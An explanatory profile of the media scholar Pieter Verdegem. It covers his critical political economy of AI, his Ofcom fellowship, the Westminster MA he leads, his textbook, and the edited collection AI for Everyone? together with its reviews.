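It is hard to know how much of this change came from the participants, because the organisers had opened with stories of injustice and introduced their own approach, and there was no comparison group. The organisers acknowledge that most participants were middle class, and that funding from a research "impact" scheme kept them from leaving the agenda as open as the tradition requires.

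Participants proposed a reality show in which people spend a week with somebody else's devices and recommendations, and a feature called "Have you also heard?", which would point social media users to different views on an issue. Neither would change who owns anything, although participants had asked who profits from AI. In the project's report, *AI for Social Good?*, Medrado and Verdegem present the proposals as initial ideas, not as solutions.

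Medrado and Verdegem also touch on AI safety in the 2024 article. They connect the "control problem", the need to keep human beings in control of AI systems, with the participants' complaints about recommendations. They say their subject is "narrow" AI, which does a limited range of tasks, and they call the promise of machines with general intelligence questionable. The distinction between narrow and general AI is harder to maintain now that one model can write software, summarise a contract and handle a customer's complaint.

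### Recent work, and a fellowship with Ofcom

In 2023 Verdegem contributed a chapter, "Critical AI studies meets critical political economy", to the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*. It opens the part on the political economy of AI, before chapters on the AI industry and on class. He has since qualified his approach. In *Hype, Resistance, Power and Inequalities*, Xiao and Verdegem (2025) accept that political economy can become reductionist, a fault he and Fuchs had found in the Digital Agenda. They want to combine it with cultural studies, whose practitioners study how people interpret and resist technology but may overlook the structures around them. They still want to study ownership, along with power relations other than class, how people talk about AI, and resistance to it.

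In June 2025 Verdegem won a 12-month fellowship, worth £94,286.06, to study AI and public trust in information with Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. He planned to compare how media companies use AI with how people think they use it, and to find out why some media workers question, modify or reject it. He also planned to study what people need to know to judge AI-generated news, and how such news affects trust, according to CAMRI's *Pieter Verdegem awarded British Academy/BRAID Innovation Fellowship, working with Ofcom* (2025). The project was still under way in February 2026, according to CAMRI's *Pieter Verdegem publishes new article on critical AI research in Sociology Compass* (2026).

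In the University of Westminster's *Dr Pieter Verdegem awarded Innovation Fellowship from British Academy* (2025), he called the fellowship a chance to "bridge academic research with regulatory practice" and hoped that his evidence would inform policy. In 2011 he had argued that researchers should both advise policymakers and hold them to account. The fellowship fits the first role, but the second may be harder from inside a host organisation. Host organisations helped to design each project to suit their own priorities, according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* (2025). Ofcom oversees post, broadcasting and telecommunications, three of the four sectors that Verdegem named in 2022 as precedents for democratic control of AI. The project's published questions do not include who should own AI.

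## What does he teach and edit at Westminster?

Verdegem's students can study who owns AI. They also learn to build a database and do their own research. Many of the jobs the university tells them about are in marketing and data analysis.

### The master's course

Westminster approved the course in July 2018 as an MA in Data, Culture and Society. The University of Westminster's *Programme Specification* (2018), for students starting in September 2019, names Jacob Johanssen as course leader. Verdegem and Fuchs were then members of the course team. Verdegem had taken over as leader by the time he sent *Reminder*, a call for applications, to a mailing list for internet researchers. He signed it as course leader and linked to the course page for 2020–21.

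The same course is now called AI, Data and Communication. The University of Westminster's *Course Overview* describes the MA as "formerly titled" Data, Culture and Society, and the four compulsory modules have kept their codes. The university's *Programme Specification* for 2022–23 still uses the old title, and its 2024–25 course page, *AI, Data and Communication MA*, uses the new one.

The title of the master's course has changed more than its content. The University of Westminster's *Programme Specification* for 2026–27 gives the same six aims as the 2018 version, word for word, and none of them mentions AI. The only module with AI in its name, Artificial Intelligence and Society, has always been optional, so students can earn a master's degree with AI in its title without taking it. They would still encounter AI in the compulsory research methods module, which covers ways of studying AI,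 social media and big data.

Full-time students finish in a year and part-time students in two. The compulsory modules are:

- **Data in Communication and Society**, on theories of how data and society affect each other. Students make a creative data project and write an essay.
- **Data System Concepts and Fundamentals**, on how computer systems store and retrieve data, with practical sessions and the only exam in the compulsory part of the course.
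- **Data and Digital Research Methods**, in which small groups carry out a research project.
- **Major Project**, a dissertation of 15,000 words or a practical piece with a written report. It counts for a third of the degree.

The module on data systems is unusual in a media department, but it is useful. A graduate who has built a small database is better able to ask a hospital's software supplier who can open patients' records and how long the supplier keeps them.

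Students also choose three optional modules from a list that has grown from ten in 2019–20 to fifteen in 2026–27. Three law modules, on data, digital disruption and technological risk, have replaced a single one on electronic commerce. Students who know some statistics can take machine learning. Other options include Political Economy of Communication, which is closest to Verdegem's approach, and a business module in which students plan a digital media start-up and pitch it to an industry panel.

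The jobs that the University of Westminster advertises include data policy adviser, marketing data manager and customer data manager. The last two involve organising customer records so that a company can make money from those records, which is close to what Verdegem calls commodification. He could reply that such a company needs somebody who knows what is wrong with collecting data without meaningful consent. Whether that person could change much would depend on the employer. Graduates have gone to PricewaterhouseCoopers, the publisher Hearst UK, the UK government and the United Nations.

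Verdegem teaches compulsory undergraduate and postgraduate modules every year, according to his University of Westminster profile. He invites PhD proposals on topics close to those of the MA, so a student could plausibly develop a dissertation into one.

He is also a Senior Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a British body for university teaching that is now part of the charity Advance HE. Senior Fellow is the third of four grades and recognises people who have taught effectively over a sustained period and have led or supported the teaching of colleagues, for example by running a course. It is a professional recognition, unlike the Ofcom fellowship, which funds research.

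### The textbook

Verdegem's textbook *Understanding Data, Culture and Society* takes its title from the course's old name. Sage published it on 2 December 2024, though its official publication year is 2025. It has eleven chapters in four parts (CAMRI, 2024).

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Introduction | 1. How to Study Data, Culture and Society; 2. Data, Algorithms and Society |
| Structures and Foundations | 3. Capitalism in the Age of Data; 4. Data, Democracy and Politics; 5. Data, Identity and Subjectivity; 6. Data, Machine Learning and AI |
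| Applications and Controversies | 7. Data, Industries and Globalisation; 8. Data, Tech and Inequalities; 9. Data, Journalism and Disinformation; 10. Data, Automation and Work |
| Conclusion | 11. Data Justice, Activism and Resistance |

Capitalism comes first among the foundations, before democracy, identity and AI, as one would expect from a political economist, who thinks that ownership helps to explain the rest. The eighth chapter covers inequality, his subject at Ghent, and the ninth covers journalism and disinformation, which are close to his work with Ofcom.

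Every chapter includes case studies, and the book's description mentions step counts as something companies now turn into data. The step count shows how a case can make a concept clearer. A woman wearing a fitness band may see the number as a record of her walk. The company that made the band might use it to decide which product to advertise to her, and a life insurer might want it as evidence of her health. A student who follows this one number can see why datafication raises questions about ownership and consent, and can also ask whether the insurer would learn much from it.

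The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists five comments on *Understanding Data, Culture and Society* under the heading "Reviews / Votes". All five are favourable, but they are endorsements of the kind publishers collect to promote a book, not independent reviews. One is by Lina Dencik, who had contributed a chapter to Verdegem's edited collection. The comments are more useful for learning what kind of book it is than for judging its quality. Jean-Christophe Plantin describes it as rooted in political economy but in conversation with neighbouring disciplines, and Ryan Burns recommends it for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates.

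### *AI for Everyone?* and its three principles

The edited collection, *AI for Everyone?*, came out three years earlier, in September 2021, and is open access. After Verdegem's introduction, it has four chapters on humans and machines, five on how people talk about AI and the myths about it, and five on power and inequality.

In *Introduction* (2021), Verdegem examines the AI policies and ethical guidelines of the time and concludes that they leave out power, by which he means the capacity to influence what other people do or believe. One of his examples is the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which came out of a conference of more than 100 researchers and other experts. One principle is that the prosperity AI creates should benefit all of humanity. Verdegem does not dispute the principles themselves, but he objects that they do not make clear who is responsible for them or how anyone could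 enforce them. He also distrusts the involvement of Google, Facebook and Apple.

He also warns of "ethics washing", in which a company exaggerates its good intentions or offers ethics as a substitute for regulation. He notes that most of the work on guidelines is done in North America, the European Union, Japan and a few other countries, which leaves out much of the world.

Following the sociologist John Thompson, he distinguishes several kinds of power and applies three of them to AI. Economic power belongs to the few companies with enough data, staff and computing. Political power includes deciding the categories AI systems use. For example, software that sorts job applicants into strong and weak ones depends on somebody's idea of a strong applicant. Symbolic power is influence over how people understand AI, such as whether they come to think only one kind of AI is possible.

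Verdegem proposes a "radical democratisation" of AI, based on three principles. He adapts them from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, a critic of capitalism who wanted a society built on equality, democracy and solidarity.

1. AI should be accessible to everyone. Verdegem asks for equal access to its benefits, which is more than an equal opportunity to obtain them, and wants particular attention to future generations and the environment.
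2. AI should represent everyone. All groups should have a say in which AI systems people develop, and the public should have enough control to counterbalance states and corporations.
3. AI should be beneficial to everyone. Here Verdegem draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives.

The second principle matters most for his argument. A company that gave everybody a good chatbot for free would nearly meet the first, but its users would still have no say in how it worked. The third depends on whose objectives count. Software that helps a landlord find the highest rent a tenant will pay achieves the landlord's objectives very well. Unless both can influence the rules, "our objectives" could mean only those of the software's buyer.

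Verdegem's objection to Asilomar also applies to these principles, since he does not say in the introduction who would enforce them. He partly answered that question in his 2022 article, where he proposed data trusts, public computing and common ownership.

### Where the contributors differ

Not all the other contributors share his approach. Andreas Kaplan, a management scholar, writes about how people will live and work alongside machines. He notes that AI could already translate languages and diagnose illnesses, in several cases better than human workers. He considers both a future in which AI complements people and one of mass unemployment, and expects the state to set the rules in either case.

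Dan McQuillan suggests people's councils for AI as a form of solidarity and mutual aid in times of crisis. In the final chapter, Lina Dencik proposes "data justice unionism", in which workers' collective rights would be the basis for governing AI at work.

Suppose a warehouse installs software to set how fast its staff fetch goods. On Kaplan's view, legislators would set the maximum pace. Dencik would want a union to negotiate over the software, and McQuillan would presumably want a council of the people affected to decide whether the warehouse should use it at all. All three would limit the employer's freedom, but a law could cover every warehouse in the country, while a union or council would know more about this one. Verdegem's second principle is compatible with any of these arrangements, so it does not settle the choice between them.

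Verdegem and Benedetta Brevini also differ over European AI policy. Verdegem calls the EU's guidelines for "trustworthy AI" vague, pointing out that very few people would favour unlawful AI, but he finds their more specific aims helpful, such as human oversight and transparency. Brevini is more critical, arguing that European policymakers help to legitimise capitalism by talking about AI as a kind of technological saviour.

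### The book series and the book's reception

*AI for Everyone?* belongs to Critical, Digital and Social Media Studies, a peer-reviewed book series that Fuchs edits for the University of Westminster Press. The book's front matter lists Verdegem on the series' editorial board in 2021, along with 22 others, including his CAMRI colleague Peter Goodwin. By then, four books in the series had "commons" in their titles. One was about companies' involvement in free software, and Vasilis Kostakis, who later wrote about AI as a commons, co-wrote another.

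Verdegem's own university press published his book, in a series edited by a close colleague and with Verdegem on the board. University presses do publish their universities' staff, and reviewers assessed the full text, but opinions from outside Westminster are more useful for judging the book than the publisher's description.

Yanling Zhu of the University of Glasgow praises the book's range of disciplines and rich case studies in *Pieter Verdegem (Ed.), AI for Everyone?* (Zhu, 2022), a review for the *International Journal of Communication*. Zhu also praises the "remarkable nuances" with which contributors to the last part discuss the relation between humans and machines. Zhu gives particular attention to Brevini's chapter, which Zhu reads as pointing to a need for legislation on how companies and governments collect and use data.

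Zhu's main reservation is that the book has too little theory about AI ethics and governance, which limits the depth of its analysis. Zhu wanted a new framework for how innovation and regulation affect each other, and more discussion of how regulation works. This is a fair criticism of the introduction, where Verdegem explains what is wrong with existing guidelines much more clearly than what should replace them, but it is less fair to the book as a whole. Asvatha Babu and Saif Shahin devote a chapter to California's ban on facial recognition, and Dencik's proposal is a theory of governance, though only for the workplace.

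In 2022 Britain's Media, Communication and Cultural Studies Association (MeCCSA) shortlisted the book for Edited Collection of the Year, according to the University of Westminster's *Dr Pieter Verdegem's book shortlisted for prestigious MeCCSA award* (2022). Other scholars nominated work from 2021, and a panel chosen by the association's executive committee drew up the shortlist. The judges quoted by MeCCSA (2022) called Verdegem's book "original and timely" and approved of its challenge to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The only other shortlisted collection was about romance and social bonding in contemporary culture.
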